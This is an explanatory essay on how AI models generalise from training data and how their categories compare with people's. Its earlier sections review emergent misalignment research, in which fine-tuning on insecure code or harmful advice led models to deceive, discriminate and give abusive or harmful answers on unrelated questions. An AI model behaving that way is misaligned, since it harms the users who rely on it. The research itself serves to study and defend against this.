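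| What the model might learn | Prior | Chance of an old name each time |
|---|---|---|
| Modern assistant on every subject | about 0.999 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nineteenth-century speaker on every subject | 0.001 | 1 |
| Nineteenth-century speaker on birds, modern assistant otherwise | 0.00001 | 1 |

The modern assistant starts out far more probable, but each old name cuts its relative probability by a factor of 1,000. After two examples, the nineteenth-century speaker is about 1,000 times as probable. The concepts in the last two rows fit every bird name equally well, so the broad concept is still 100 times as probable as the narrow one after all 208 examples.

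On this account, adding a few ordinary questions with modern answers to the training data should change the outcome. Suppose one of them is the question about the number of states, with the answer 50, and a nineteenth-century speaker would give that answer only once in 1,000 times. That single example would make the narrow concept 10 times as probable as the broad one. A real network may need many more examples, since gradient descent can be slow to correct a preference that has already shaped the network's weights.

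This explanation requires the narrow concept to start with a lower prior than the broad one. Betley and colleagues suggest that it did because GPT-4.1 had read many texts by or about people in the nineteenth century, but none in which someone belongs to that century only when naming birds. They also trained the model with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of adjustable weights and leaves the original ones fixed. With such limited training, the model probably had to build on distinctions it already made, including "nineteenth century".

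This explanation is plausible, but Betley and colleagues acknowledge that they worked it out after seeing the result. If the model had used old names only for birds, one could have explained that too, since modern books on the history of science often use old terms for one subject and current English for everything else. As with grue, calling the broad concept simpler explains little without an independent measure of simplicity.

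Betley and colleagues cite a 2025 study that used one such measure in a related case. Edward Turner and colleagues trained models on harmful medical advice and compared versions that behaved badly only on medical questions with versions that behaved badly in general. When both fit the training data equally well, the narrow versions were more complex, as measured by the overall size of their weights. Betley and colleagues propose the same test for the bird names.

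### Bad answers in one field and bad conduct in others

The study of harmful advice belongs to a line of research that predates the experiment with bird names. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on computer code with security flaws and found that it then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Others got similar results by training on incorrect medical or financial advice. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. The concepts "give bad answers about medicine" and "give bad answers" fit a collection of bad medical answers equally well.

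Domingues and colleagues measured how far the bad conduct spreads. They fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad conduct, including deception, discrimination and abusive language. They left out items on the same subject as the training data. Their score compares the rate of bad conduct before and after fine-tuning:

(new rate − old rate)/(1 − old rate).

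A rise from 20% to 60% therefore scores 0.5, and no change scores 0. Model size did not predict the average score across the datasets and kinds of conduct. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.57, Llama-3.3-70B 0.31, five other models between 0.08 and 0.24, and Qwen3.8-27B 0.001.

For 12 of the 13 datasets, the researchers also trained each model on the same questions with good answers. These controls scored close to zero, so the spread came from the bad answers, not from the questions or fine-tuning in general.

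The highest score may overstate the change in behavior, because Ministral also lost about 7 percentage points on tests of general ability and gave coherent answers less often. The near-zero score for Qwen3.8-27B is also hard to interpret. Because of the model's unusual architecture, the added LoRA weights reached the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, and Domingues and colleagues think this could explain why its behavior hardly changed. If so, the score reflects how they fine-tuned the model and doesn't show a bias toward narrow concepts. They also trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

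Most earlier studies judged how far bad behavior spread from answers to eight open-ended questions. The models trained on insecure code gave essentially no bad answers to those questions on average, yet their score for discrimination on the larger test rose to 0.18. A model can therefore seem to have learned only the narrow concept because the test questions don't cover the behavior that changed.

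### Looking for a narrower solution

If the broad concept wins only because of how training proceeds, training the model differently might lead to the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tested this with Qwen2.5-32B and a dataset of risky financial advice. They varied the learning-rate schedule, which controls how the size of the training steps rises and falls, and looked for runs that fitted the financial advice better than another run did and also behaved better on other questions.

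They found no substantial exceptions. With at least 200 test questions, the largest such advantage was only about 2 to 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100. With 24 questions it was 10 to 19 points, but it shrank as they added questions, so most of it was probably due to chance. In general, the better a run fitted the financial advice, the worse it behaved elsewhere.

This rules out one easy remedy for one model and one dataset, but narrow solutions exist, as in the case of the harmful medical advice. Zhang and colleagues cite Anna Soligo and colleagues, who measured efficiency and stability and found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one. The preference for broad misconduct is therefore a soft bias, though ordinary fine-tuning seldom leads to the narrow solution.

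Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the spread depends on what the model was like beforehand. Before fine-tuning, they recorded its internal activity as it read each test question, and used this to predict how harmful its answer would be afterwards. The predictions accounted for 20% to 50% of the variation between questions. This method worked with both the instruction-following model and the original pretrained model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The rest of the variation must come partly from the fine-tuning data, since different datasets produced different patterns of misconduct in the same model.

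### Nearby questions and distant ones

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) made a similar prediction using only the distance between a test question and the average training question, measured in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. They used 822 questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the fine-tuned models gave more harmful answers to questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. These distances barely correlated (−0.07) with how harmful the answers were before fine-tuning.

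The correlation is less impressive than it looks. Li and colleagues averaged the answers in groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise, and reported the layer of each model that gave the best result. For three of the four datasets, questions close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to answer harmfully. The insecure code dataset was the exception, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

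The form of the examples also mattered. When Li and colleagues presented the same content as computer code instead of advice, the rate of broad misconduct was about half as high on average. A person would probably think the two versions teach the same lesson. But the test questions were more like requests for advice than for code, which may be why the advice had more effect on the answers.

Li and colleagues use these results to argue against a popular explanation, that fine-tuning on bad answers makes the model adopt an evil persona. When they simply instructed a model to be evil, its answers were no worse on questions near the training data than on distant ones. They also looked for the direction in a model's internal activity that goes with misconduct. A single evil persona should produce much the same direction whatever the training data. In one model, the directions after medical and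 financial training were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those after medical training and after training on insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).

This is good evidence against one fixed character that takes over every answer, but weaker evidence against the comparison of prior and fit, which allows for many characters and habits at once. If some of these apply only to requests for advice and others apply to every request, both groups will contribute bad answers to a request for advice, but only the second will to a request for code. Averaging over them would make bad answers less frequent the further a request is from the fine-tuning data, much as "numbers around 16" in the number game makes a number less likely to be accepted the further it is from 16.

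### Task, topic and pretraining

The contrast between "medicine" and "everything" leaves out the concepts between them. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) separated a question's topic from its task. They combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They then fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination and tested them on all twelve.

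Misconduct spread more readily to other topics than to other tasks. A model trained on bad medical tutoring, for instance, would be more likely to tutor badly in sport than to write a bad critique about medicine. Advice and tutoring were a partial exception. Misconduct in either one spread strongly to the other, perhaps because both tell the user directly what to do. Calling such a dataset "medical" names it by its topic, which limits the spread less than its task does.

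To find out why fine-tuning on some tasks spreads more than on others, Askin and colleagues built an artificial setup in which they controlled all the training. They pretrained a small model from scratch on sequences of made-up steps. Each task had two acceptable kinds of answer, such as the last step of the sequence or the first. They trained the model to give one kind throughout, then fine-tuned it to give the other for one task and topic. Neither kind is harmful, so the experiment concerns only how a change of answer spreads.

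The change spread further across topics when the model had already learned the task well, possibly because the model performs a well-learned task the same way for every topic, so changing it for one changes it for all. It may handle a poorly learned task separately for each topic. But this comparison included only six tasks, and part of the difference arose because harder tasks were also harder to change in the first place.

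Askin and colleagues then varied the pretraining mix. For the hardest task, they raised the share of second-kind answers in pretraining from 32.5% to 100%. After the same later training, the spread to other topics rose from about 7% to 15%. As a share of the change in the trained topic, it rose from 20% to 37%. For the easiest task, the mix made little difference.

This experiment supports the idea that pretraining acts as the bias more directly than the explanation of the bird names does, because the researchers changed the pretraining and kept the fine-tuning the same. However, it used a small model and artificial sequences, and a large model's pretraining differs in many more ways than the share of one kind of answer.

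### Length and reversal

Several researchers had reported that a little training on good answers quickly reverses the spread of misconduct. To test this, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on sound advice, then on risky advice again. The first round produced broad misconduct, which fell sharply after only 40 examples of sound advice in the second round and hardly returned in the third. The small correction also seemed to have made the model resistant to further bad training.

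The sound answers, however, were much longer than the risky ones, so the model could respond to the difference in length or in quality. When the researchers shortened the sound answers to match, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the second round of risky advice produced broad misconduct again.

Rao and colleagues call the effect brittle, but they reproduced the original spread, and their results cast more doubt on the claims of quick and lasting reversal. They used one model and mainly one dataset. Askin and colleagues also found that good answers from almost any topic and task reduced misconduct to near zero, though future work should check whether the length of the answers contributed there too.

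### What people would have expected

Domingues and colleagues describe the usual expectation that fine-tuning on a narrow task will change how a model performs that task and little else. People think of teaching a skill in the same way, since somebody who learns old bird names for a quiz doesn't forget how many states there are.

But pretraining teaches a language model to predict text. If you overheard a stranger using only bird names from the 1880s and had to guess which recent invention they would mention, the telegraph would be a reasonable guess. The model's choice seems strange mainly because its developers thought of the examples as lessons, while pretraining had prepared it to use them as evidence about who was speaking.

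Machine-learning researchers also find such effects hard to foresee. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked them to predict which unexpected behaviour a model would pick up from each of 64 datasets. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing and 86% for a leading language model. Ye and colleagues were looking for datasets with surprising effects, so people may do better on ordinary training data. The language model's higher accuracy suggests that the datasets contain clues that people miss. The language model may also have benefited from training on much the same kinds of text as the models whose behaviour it was predicting.

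## Everyday categories: how closely models' boundaries follow people's

Nearly everyone agrees that a chair is furniture and a cucumber isn't, but people disagree about bookends. A category boundary separates what a person or system counts as a member of a category from what it doesn't. People draw this boundary in different places for many everyday words, so we need to know how much they differ before we can say whether a model's boundary matches theirs.

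### Typical members and borderline ones

In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch asked people to rate how good an example of its category each item was, a quality psychologists call typicality. They rated an orange as a better example of a fruit than a squash. Rosch and Carolyn Mervis explained typicality by family resemblance, meaning that typical members share many features with other members. Hampton (2024) notes in *Varieties of Natural Concepts* that typicality also predicts how quickly people make decisions about an item, what they infer from it and how well they remember it.

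Differences in typicality don't show that a boundary is unclear. Some British citizens are more typical than others, but the law determines who is a citizen. Researchers have to ask about membership directly to find out about boundaries.

McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students to say yes or no to 540 pairs, such as "apple" and "fruit", and repeated the test in a second session. Another 24 students rated how typical the items were. The students agreed about highly typical members and unrelated items, but they disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends as furniture, and on these they often contradicted their own earlier answers. According to a textbook chapter, *5.2 Nature of Categories*, they changed their minds about borderline items up to 22% of the time.

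Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalysed 482 of these pairs in 17 categories. For 324 of them, between 5% and 95% of the students said yes. The lists included many borderline items, so this isn't an estimate of how often everyday words are unclear. But it shows how gradual the boundary is, and typicality predicted about 86% of the variation in the share of students who said yes. Hampton's fitted curve was

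z = −2.91 + 0.57 × typicality,

where typicality goes up to about 10, after an adjustment for differences between categories, and the share who say yes is the part of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An item with a typicality of 3 gets a yes from about 12% of people, one with 5.1 from half, one with 7 from 86% and one with 9 from 99%.

Thirty-six items didn't fit the curve well. Fewer students called a whale a fish than its typicality predicted, and more called a tomato a fruit. Hampton suggests that people weigh appearance more when they rate typicality, and an item's underlying nature more when they decide on membership. So a model that got typicality exactly right could still classify whales as fish.

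*A Mixture Approach to Vagueness and Ambiguity* (Verheyen and Storms, 2013) uses sports to illustrate two reasons people can disagree about whether an item belongs to a category. One person may think a sport has to be strenuous, while another thinks it has to have rules. They would agree that football is a sport but disagree about hiking and darts. Or two people may both think a sport has to be strenuous but disagree about whether hiking is strenuous enough.

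The same person can also switch criteria. In *Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies*, Verheyen, White and Égré (2019) asked 60 students about 132 pairs in two sessions and traced several of the changed answers to students using a different criterion the second time.

People's answers also don't always fit a single rule. Hampton's review reports that people call a child's car seat a chair and call chairs furniture, but don't usually call the car seat furniture. When asked whether a lift is a vehicle, 54% said yes, but 82% of another group agreed that it is "a machine that is also a vehicle". If a concept is a rule that classifies every possible item, many everyday words don't have a single concept for a model to match.

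### What counts as a match

A model could match people on clear members, borderline cases, typicality or errors, and a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on another. Suppose everyone gives the same answer for half the items on a list, and people split 60 to 40 on each of the rest. Two random people agree on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the split items, and so on 76% of the whole list. A model that matches people on the clear items and picks between the two answers at random on the rest agrees with a random person on 75% of the list. A model that always gives the majority answer agrees on 80%.

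So overall agreement barely distinguishes a person from a model that has no information about borderline cases. A model that never varies its answers scores highest, even though people's answers do vary. A better test for borderline cases compares how often the model and people answer "yes" to each item. The model's rate can be measured over repeated runs or taken from the probability it assigns to "yes".

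To match people on typicality, a model has to rank a category's members in the same order as people do. Its errors can be compared with theirs only where there is a correct answer. A model that followed biology perfectly would never call a whale a fish and would always call a tomato a fruit, so it would be more accurate than people but wouldn't share their mistakes. Many of the image models tested on silhouettes didn't share people's mistakes either.

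### Forty language models and three old datasets

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared more than 40 language models with human category data from Rosch and from McCloskey and Glucksberg, a total of 1,049 items in 34 categories. They took each word's embedding, its list of numbers inside the model, and used the k-means algorithm to divide the items into as many clusters as there were human categories. K-means assigns each item to the cluster with the nearest centre. They then scored how closely the clusters matched the human categories, with 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance.

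Every model did better than chance, and the average score was about 0.55 using each model's best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models 100 times its size. BERT is an encoder, which learns by filling in missing words from the text on both sides. Most of the larger models were decoders, which learn to predict the next word from the words before it.

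Most models matched people's judgments of typicality only weakly. Shani and colleagues measured how similar each item's embedding was to the embedding of its category name, such as "robin" and "bird", and correlated this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. For most models the correlation was below 0.2. BERT-large's input-layer embeddings reached 0.25 to 0.38, depending on the dataset. Word2Vec, a much older method that gives each word one fixed embedding, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The layers that separated categories best generally matched the typicality ratings less well.

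Shani and colleagues' test shows that language models agree with people about which category an item is closest to, such as whether an orange belongs with the apples or with the chairs. Because k-means has to put every item in some cluster, the test can't show whether an olive counts as a fruit at all, which is the kind of question that divided the students. The paper concludes that models miss the internal structure of human categories but capture their boundaries, and the claim about boundaries goes too far.

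Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. Shani and colleagues report an average score of about 0.45 for input-layer embeddings, but in their breakdown by model, BERT-large scores only 0.16 to 0.27 and most decoders score less than 0.1.

The encoders' lead is better supported, because it persisted when the researchers compared model families trained on similar data. But it may reflect where models store information more than how much they store. The researchers put each word into the sentence "This is a {word}." In a decoder, the activity at "chair" has to help predict what comes after "chair", and much of that has little to do with furniture. A decoder could contain a great deal of information about chairs that this comparison doesn't detect.

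### The price of a category

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficient the categories are. They started from the information bottleneck, a method for summarising data that keeps as little information as possible about individual items and as much as possible about something else of interest. For instance, a doctor who sorts patients by illness might ignore most details about each patient but keep those that predict which treatment will work.

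The old datasets contain no equivalent of the treatment, so the researchers used the spread of the items within each category instead. Their score is

L = I(X; C) + β × spread,

where lower is better and they set β to 1. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its category. I(X; C) is the number of bits that the category tells us about which item we have. With N items and n_c of them in category c,

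I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n_c log₂ n_c.

Putting all N items in one big category takes zero bits but leaves a large spread within it. Giving each item its own category eliminates the spread but requires log₂ N bits.

Suppose a model represents each of six animals by a single number: robin 0, sparrow 1, bat 2, penguin 6, seal 7 and walrus 8. K-means clusters the first three together and the last three together, roughly "flies" and "swims", whereas people divide the six animals into birds and mammals.

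| Grouping | Bits | Spread | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| robin, sparrow, bat / penguin, seal, walrus | 1 | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| robin, sparrow, penguin / bat, seal, walrus | 1 | 6.89 | 7.89 |

Both groupings narrow six animals to three, which gives one bit of information. The human grouping scores as much less efficient only because the positions came from the model. If we swap the bat and the penguin so that the positions reflect ancestry, the two groupings exchange scores.

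Shani and colleagues found that the models' clusters always scored better than human categories. They conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep an "inefficient" richness of meaning. However, they appear to have measured the spread of human categories in the models' own embeddings, which is what k-means minimizes, so the models' clusters had a large built-in advantage. The result shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's embeddings, but not that people and models optimize for different things.

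Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant relationship between L and scores on a standard test of knowledge and reasoning. They also describe their measures as one of many ways to study how people form concepts, not a full account.

### What models say when asked

Similarity between embeddings is weak evidence about how a model would classify something. It combines all the numbers in an embedding, but a model can answer a question using only the numbers that matter for it. So a language model's answers may be closer to people's than you would expect from its embeddings.

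*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026) offers some support for this. In it, models rated how likely a member of a category is to have a certain feature. Their ratings for 64 features correlated with people's at between 0.38 and 0.85, depending on the model. Ratings averaged over groups of models correlated at 0.79 to 0.87. These are judgments about features, not typicality or membership, so we can't compare the numbers directly with those of Shani and colleagues. But they suggest that asking a model can reveal much more agreement with people than measuring distances inside it.

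An intermediate method is to measure how predictable a sentence is to a model. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) did this for Italian categories, comparing sentences of the form "X is a type of Y" for the examples that people produced most and least readily. The models were better at picking the typical example when the two examples differed greatly in typicality for people. The paper also notes that earlier studies found only a moderate correlation between models and people on typicality.

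When asked to name an example of a category, models vary much less than people. *The One-Word Census* (2026) asked 105 language models for members of categories such as "a fruit" and compared the answers with published data on people. Across 14 categories, the models' most common answer made up 75% of their answers on average, while people's most common answer made up 34% of theirs. The two groups had the same most common answer in only five categories. The models' answers were mostly ordinary, since 92% of them matched an answer from at least one person. But when asked for a fruit, 14% of people named an orange first, while models named it in only 3 of 828 answers. The procedures for people and models differed, so the exact size of the gap isn't reliable.

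This low variety can hide borderline cases. If 60% of people call an item a fruit and every model does too, the models agree with the majority, but their answers don't show that the item is borderline.

Shani and colleagues needed access to embeddings, so they couldn't test closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. A more direct comparison would be to ask current models McCloskey and Glucksberg's yes-or-no questions many times and check whether the models' answers vary on the same items as people's.

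### Colour names

Languages divide colours differently, so a model that disagrees with English speakers about colour may still be within the range of human systems. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of 110 unwritten languages name a standard set of 330 colour chips, and their naming systems vary only within limits.

Efficiency explains some of those limits. In colour naming, the information bottleneck has the outside quantity that the furniture and fruit data lacked, which is the colour the speaker has in mind. A good naming system is simple but still lets a listener work out roughly which colour the speaker meant. In 2018, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues showed that the languages in the survey come close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy.

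Many colour-naming systems that no language uses are also efficient. In *Cultural Evolution via Iterated Learning and Communication Explains Efficient Color Naming Systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) generated 800 artificial systems by choosing central colours at random and grouping other colours around them. These systems tended to be even more efficient than the human ones, but 38% of them were clearly unlike any in the survey. A learner that looked only for efficiency would therefore have a good chance of learning categories that people don't have.

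The researchers then tried to find a process that leads to human-like systems. They trained pairs of small neural networks, a speaker and a listener. In each generation, a new speaker learned colour names from examples that the previous speaker had produced, starting from random names. The speaker and listener then played a game in which the speaker named a colour and the listener guessed which chip it was. They earned a larger reward the closer the guess was:

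reward = e^(−0.001 × distance²).

A guess 10 units away earned 90% of the full reward, and one 50 units away earned about 8%.

After many generations, the networks' naming systems were about as efficient as the random systems and more similar to those of human languages. Neither learning across generations nor playing the game produced this result as clearly on its own. Even networks that could use 100 names developed systems no more complex than human ones.

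This is good evidence that the way people pass on and use words helps to shape their categories. It isn't evidence that networks would learn human colour categories from raw light, because the researchers described each colour by its position in CIELAB, a colour space designed to approximate human vision, and used the same space to calculate the distance in the reward. The networks were therefore given a measure of colour similarity based on human vision, and had to learn only where to divide the colours.

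Networks can also drift away from human categories after learning them. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) first trained speaker and listener networks on English colour names that people had used in a game. The networks then played a similar game with each other, in which the listener picked the named colour chip from three. They communicated well, but their categories became oddly shaped.

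Human colour categories are usually close to convex, so if two shades are both green, the shades between them are green too. After the game, the networks might use "green" for two separate patches of colour and another word for the shades in between. This odd meaning earned nearly the same reward as the human one, because a name only had to separate the right chip from two others, and a pair of networks can settle on a private code.

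Zhang and colleagues first changed the game so that each speaker played with 5 or 30 listeners in turn, which makes a private code harder to maintain and led to more convex categories. They also repeated the examples of rare colour words during the first stage of training, so that the speakers kept a larger vocabulary. Combining moderate repetition with several listeners produced the most human-like systems.

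### Images made to separate two classifiers

Two networks may agree on nearly every ordinary photograph because few ordinary photographs fall where their concepts differ. Researchers can create images that do. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) took pairs of trained networks and adjusted an image's pixels until the two networks confidently gave different answers, such as 3 and 7. They did this for handwritten digits and for the categories of the CIFAR-10 photographs, then asked people to judge how likely it was that each digit or object was present.

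At least one of the two networks must mispredict people's answer, so each image is informative whatever people say. This is an advantage over the better-known adversarial examples. In those, a researcher slightly changes a photograph, assumes that people would still give it the original label, and shows that a network gives a different one.

None of the networks fully predicted people's judgments. The best ones had learned something about what images in each category look like, as well as which label to give. This makes sense because a classifier trained only on labels just has to learn a boundary between the 3s and the 7s. An image that looks like neither may lie far from that boundary, and the network will then label it very confidently.

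Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for differences that a network ignores. In colour science, metamers are physically different lights that look the same to people. A model metamer is an input that may be quite different from a natural image or sound but produces nearly the same activity at some stage of a network. The researchers started from noise and adjusted it until the activity matched, then asked people what they saw or heard.

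The earlier two-feature model shows how this can happen. With weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.3 for colour, an ordinary object (1, 3) gives an output of 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and the object (−2, 4) gives the same output, −0.2 + 1.2 = 1. The model's output therefore doesn't distinguish the two objects, but a person who goes by shape would put them in opposite categories.

Feather and colleagues generated metamers, which are images or sounds that produce nearly the same activity in a network as a natural image or sound. When they matched the activity at late stages of a network, people often couldn't recognise the metamers. This was true of both vision and hearing networks, whether trained with or without labels. Changes such as training on adversarial examples made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but people still recognised them less reliably than the networks did.

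Much of what a network treats as the same is peculiar to that network. Other networks trained on the same task often failed to recognise its metamers, and the metamers that were hard for other networks tended to be hard for people too. Some strange metamers may be inevitable, because any system that sorts things into categories has to ignore many differences. But if the networks had ignored only what the task allowed them to ignore, others trained on the same task should have recognised their metamers.

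Both methods use images that nobody would see in daily life, so a network could differ from people on these images and still share their categories for everything they normally see. That would be good enough for sorting holiday photographs. But a concept also covers items that nobody has seen, and these networks clearly differ from people on those.

Golan, Siegelman and colleagues (2023) later applied the same idea to language in *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments*. They made pairs of sentences for which two language models disagreed about which was more likely, and asked people to choose. Of the nine models tested, GPT-2 came closest to people's choices, but it still failed substantially. All nine models are now old, and the task was to judge sentences, not categories.

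### Training on human similarity judgments

If ordinary training leaves a network representing similarity differently from people, one remedy is to train it on people's similarity judgments. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, published in *Nature*. They argue that people organise what they know at several levels, from fine distinctions between dog breeds to broad ones between animals and vehicles, and that vision models don't capture all of these levels well.

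The human data came from a simple task in which people see three pictures and pick the odd one out. If s₁₂ is the similarity between pictures 1 and 2, and so on, a standard model of the choice is

P(3 is the odd one out) = e^(s₁₂) / (e^(s₁₂) + e^(s₁₃) + e^(s₂₃)).

Suppose the pictures show a dolphin, a shark and a dog. The dolphin and shark have a similarity of 2 because they look alike, the dolphin and dog 1 because both are mammals, and the shark and dog 0. The formula predicts that 67% of people pick the dog as the odd one out, 24% the shark and 9% the dolphin. A network that learns from such choices can therefore learn how divided people are as well as which picture most of them pick.

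Collecting enough human choices to retrain a large network would be very expensive, so Muttenthaler and colleagues used the choices they had to adjust one network, the teacher, until it imitated people well. They then used the teacher to generate choices for a much larger collection of pictures, and fine-tuned other pretrained vision models on those choices.

The fine-tuned models came closer to people's choices and uncertainty on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of human judgments at several levels, from fine to broad. The models also improved on ordinary machine-learning tests, such as learning a category from a few examples and classifying pictures that differed from the training data. This improvement is more surprising, because making a network more human-like could easily have reduced its accuracy, as the changes that made ResNet-50 favour shape did.

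The method works by changing the network's soft bias. When two concepts fit a few labelled examples equally well, a network that represents a dog as close to other animals is more likely to extend a label from the dog to a cat than to a rug with the same texture.

Most of what the fine-tuned models learned came from the teacher, however, so they also learned any mistakes it makes about what people would say. And similarity is only part of how people classify things. Given a dog, a dolphin and a shark, people may well pick the dog as the odd one out and still say that the dolphin isn't a fish. A network that learned only from odd-one-out judgments could copy people's sense of similarity very closely and still classify the dolphin as a fish.

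## Whether capable learners would arrive at human categories anyway

Training networks on people's similarity judgments would be unnecessary if more capable learners arrived at human categories by themselves. There is some reason to expect this, since real data are far more orderly than chance, as the compression of photograph labels showed, and people may have based their categories on patterns that any good predictor has to find. But people also choose categories to suit their needs and values, which a learner may not be able to infer from the same data.

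### A summary that works at a distance

The AI researcher John Wentworth argues in *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021) that most of the abstract concepts people use are "natural", meaning that they summarize the information needed to predict a physical system's effects far away. These summaries can be short because very little of the system's detail affects anything at that distance. Wentworth expects very different kinds of mind to learn roughly the same objects and categories that people talk about.

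Suppose a sealed box holds four pellets, each equally likely to be heavy or light, so there are 16 possible arrangements. Two instruments, far from the box and from each other, measure its gravitational pull, and each makes its own random errors. From that distance, the pull depends only on T, the number of heavy pellets. The readings, A and B, tend to rise and fall together because both depend on T. Once we know T, only the instruments' separate errors remain, and A is no help in predicting B:

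P(A, B | T) = P(A | T) × P(B | T).

The table compares T with other summaries of the box, assuming that each instrument's errors vary as much as T does.

| What we know about the box | Bits needed | Correlation left between the readings |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.50 |
| Whether T is odd or even | 1 | 0.50 |
| Whether the first pellet is heavy | 1 | 0.43 |
| T | about 2 | 0 |
| The full arrangement | 4 | 0 |

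Any summary that leaves T uncertain also leaves the readings correlated, so every summary that removes the correlation has to include T. Two learners that each look for the shortest such summary will find the same information, however differently they are built. Storing T instead of the full arrangement saves more bits as the system grows. For 1,000 pellets, the full arrangement takes 1,000 bits and T takes about 6.

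Categories are supposed to work the same way. Once a learner knows what oaks in general are like, the details of one oak are little help in predicting another. Wentworth adds that science could hardly work as it does if such summaries were rare. The argument also explains why people don't use most of the concepts that fit a set of examples. "An odd number of heavy pellets" is a definite concept, but it doesn't help to predict either reading.

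However, T is the right summary only because both instruments measure gravity. If some pellets carry an electric charge, a learner that can sense only electric fields needs the total charge instead. Wentworth could reply that both totals are natural and that learners choose from the same short list. That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that all learners arrive at the same categories.

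The condition also determines what information a summary contains but not how a learner stores it. A learner could store T without losing information in a code that puts 2 close to 4 and far from 3. If it then learned a new label for boxes with two heavy pellets, it might extend the label to boxes with four before boxes with three. Similarly, Newton's and Kepler's descriptions of an orbit can contain the same information, but a network that uses one may learn about forces much more easily than a network that uses the other.

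A later review, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from Wentworth's mathematical account of those abstractions, which the review calls the redundant information hypothesis. So the claim could be true even if Wentworth's account is wrong. The review also criticises the programme's progress and methods.

### Neighbours among pictures and captions

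Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data for different tasks are converging on a single statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. On this view, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and a learner that gets good enough at predicting either will come to represent the reality that produced them.

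"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect different networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few. Larger networks are more likely to be able to represent the best solution, if there is one. Networks also tend toward simple solutions, but this leads to convergence only if the same solutions are simple for different networks.

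They also prove that certain learners converge in an idealised world. These learners represent two things as similar to the extent that the things occur together more often than chance:

similarity(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If sea and sand each appear in 1% of scenes and appear together in 0.5%, they occur together 50 times as often as chance would predict. If every event produced exactly one picture and one sentence, with nothing lost in either, these frequencies would be the same in both, and a learner trained on the pictures would arrive at the same similarities as one trained on the sentences. Real captions don't meet this condition, since "a car" fits many different photographs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and ask how a picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech".

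Huh and colleagues tested the idea on real networks using photographs from Wikipedia and their captions. For each photograph, they found the ten others that a vision network represented as most similar. They then found the ten captions that a language model represented as most similar to that photograph's caption, and counted how many belonged to the same ten photographs. Language models that were better at predicting text generally agreed more with vision networks. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. But the highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether that is a lot.

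Agreement about broad categories alone could produce the highest score, 0.16. Suppose the test's 1,024 photographs fall into 16 equal groups, such as birds and buildings, and each network picks a photograph's ten neighbours at random from that photograph's group. On average, 10/63 of the two networks' picks will match, which is 0.16.

### What the critics found

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size can inflate measures of similarity. Wider networks describe each item with more numbers, which can create a chance resemblance. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best match. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the photographs, measured the similarity that remained, and counted only similarity above that level.

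The correction strongly affected measures that compare the whole arrangement of items. With CKA, one such measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With a measure based on shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

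In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that this conclusion mixes up two distinctions, local versus global structure and relations versus distances. For each model, they linked all the items into one network using the shortest possible set of connections, then checked whether different models had the same connections. This compares global structure without comparing distances. More capable models agreed more, even after the correction for size. When they also required the lengths of the shared connections to match, agreement weakened and the trend flattened.

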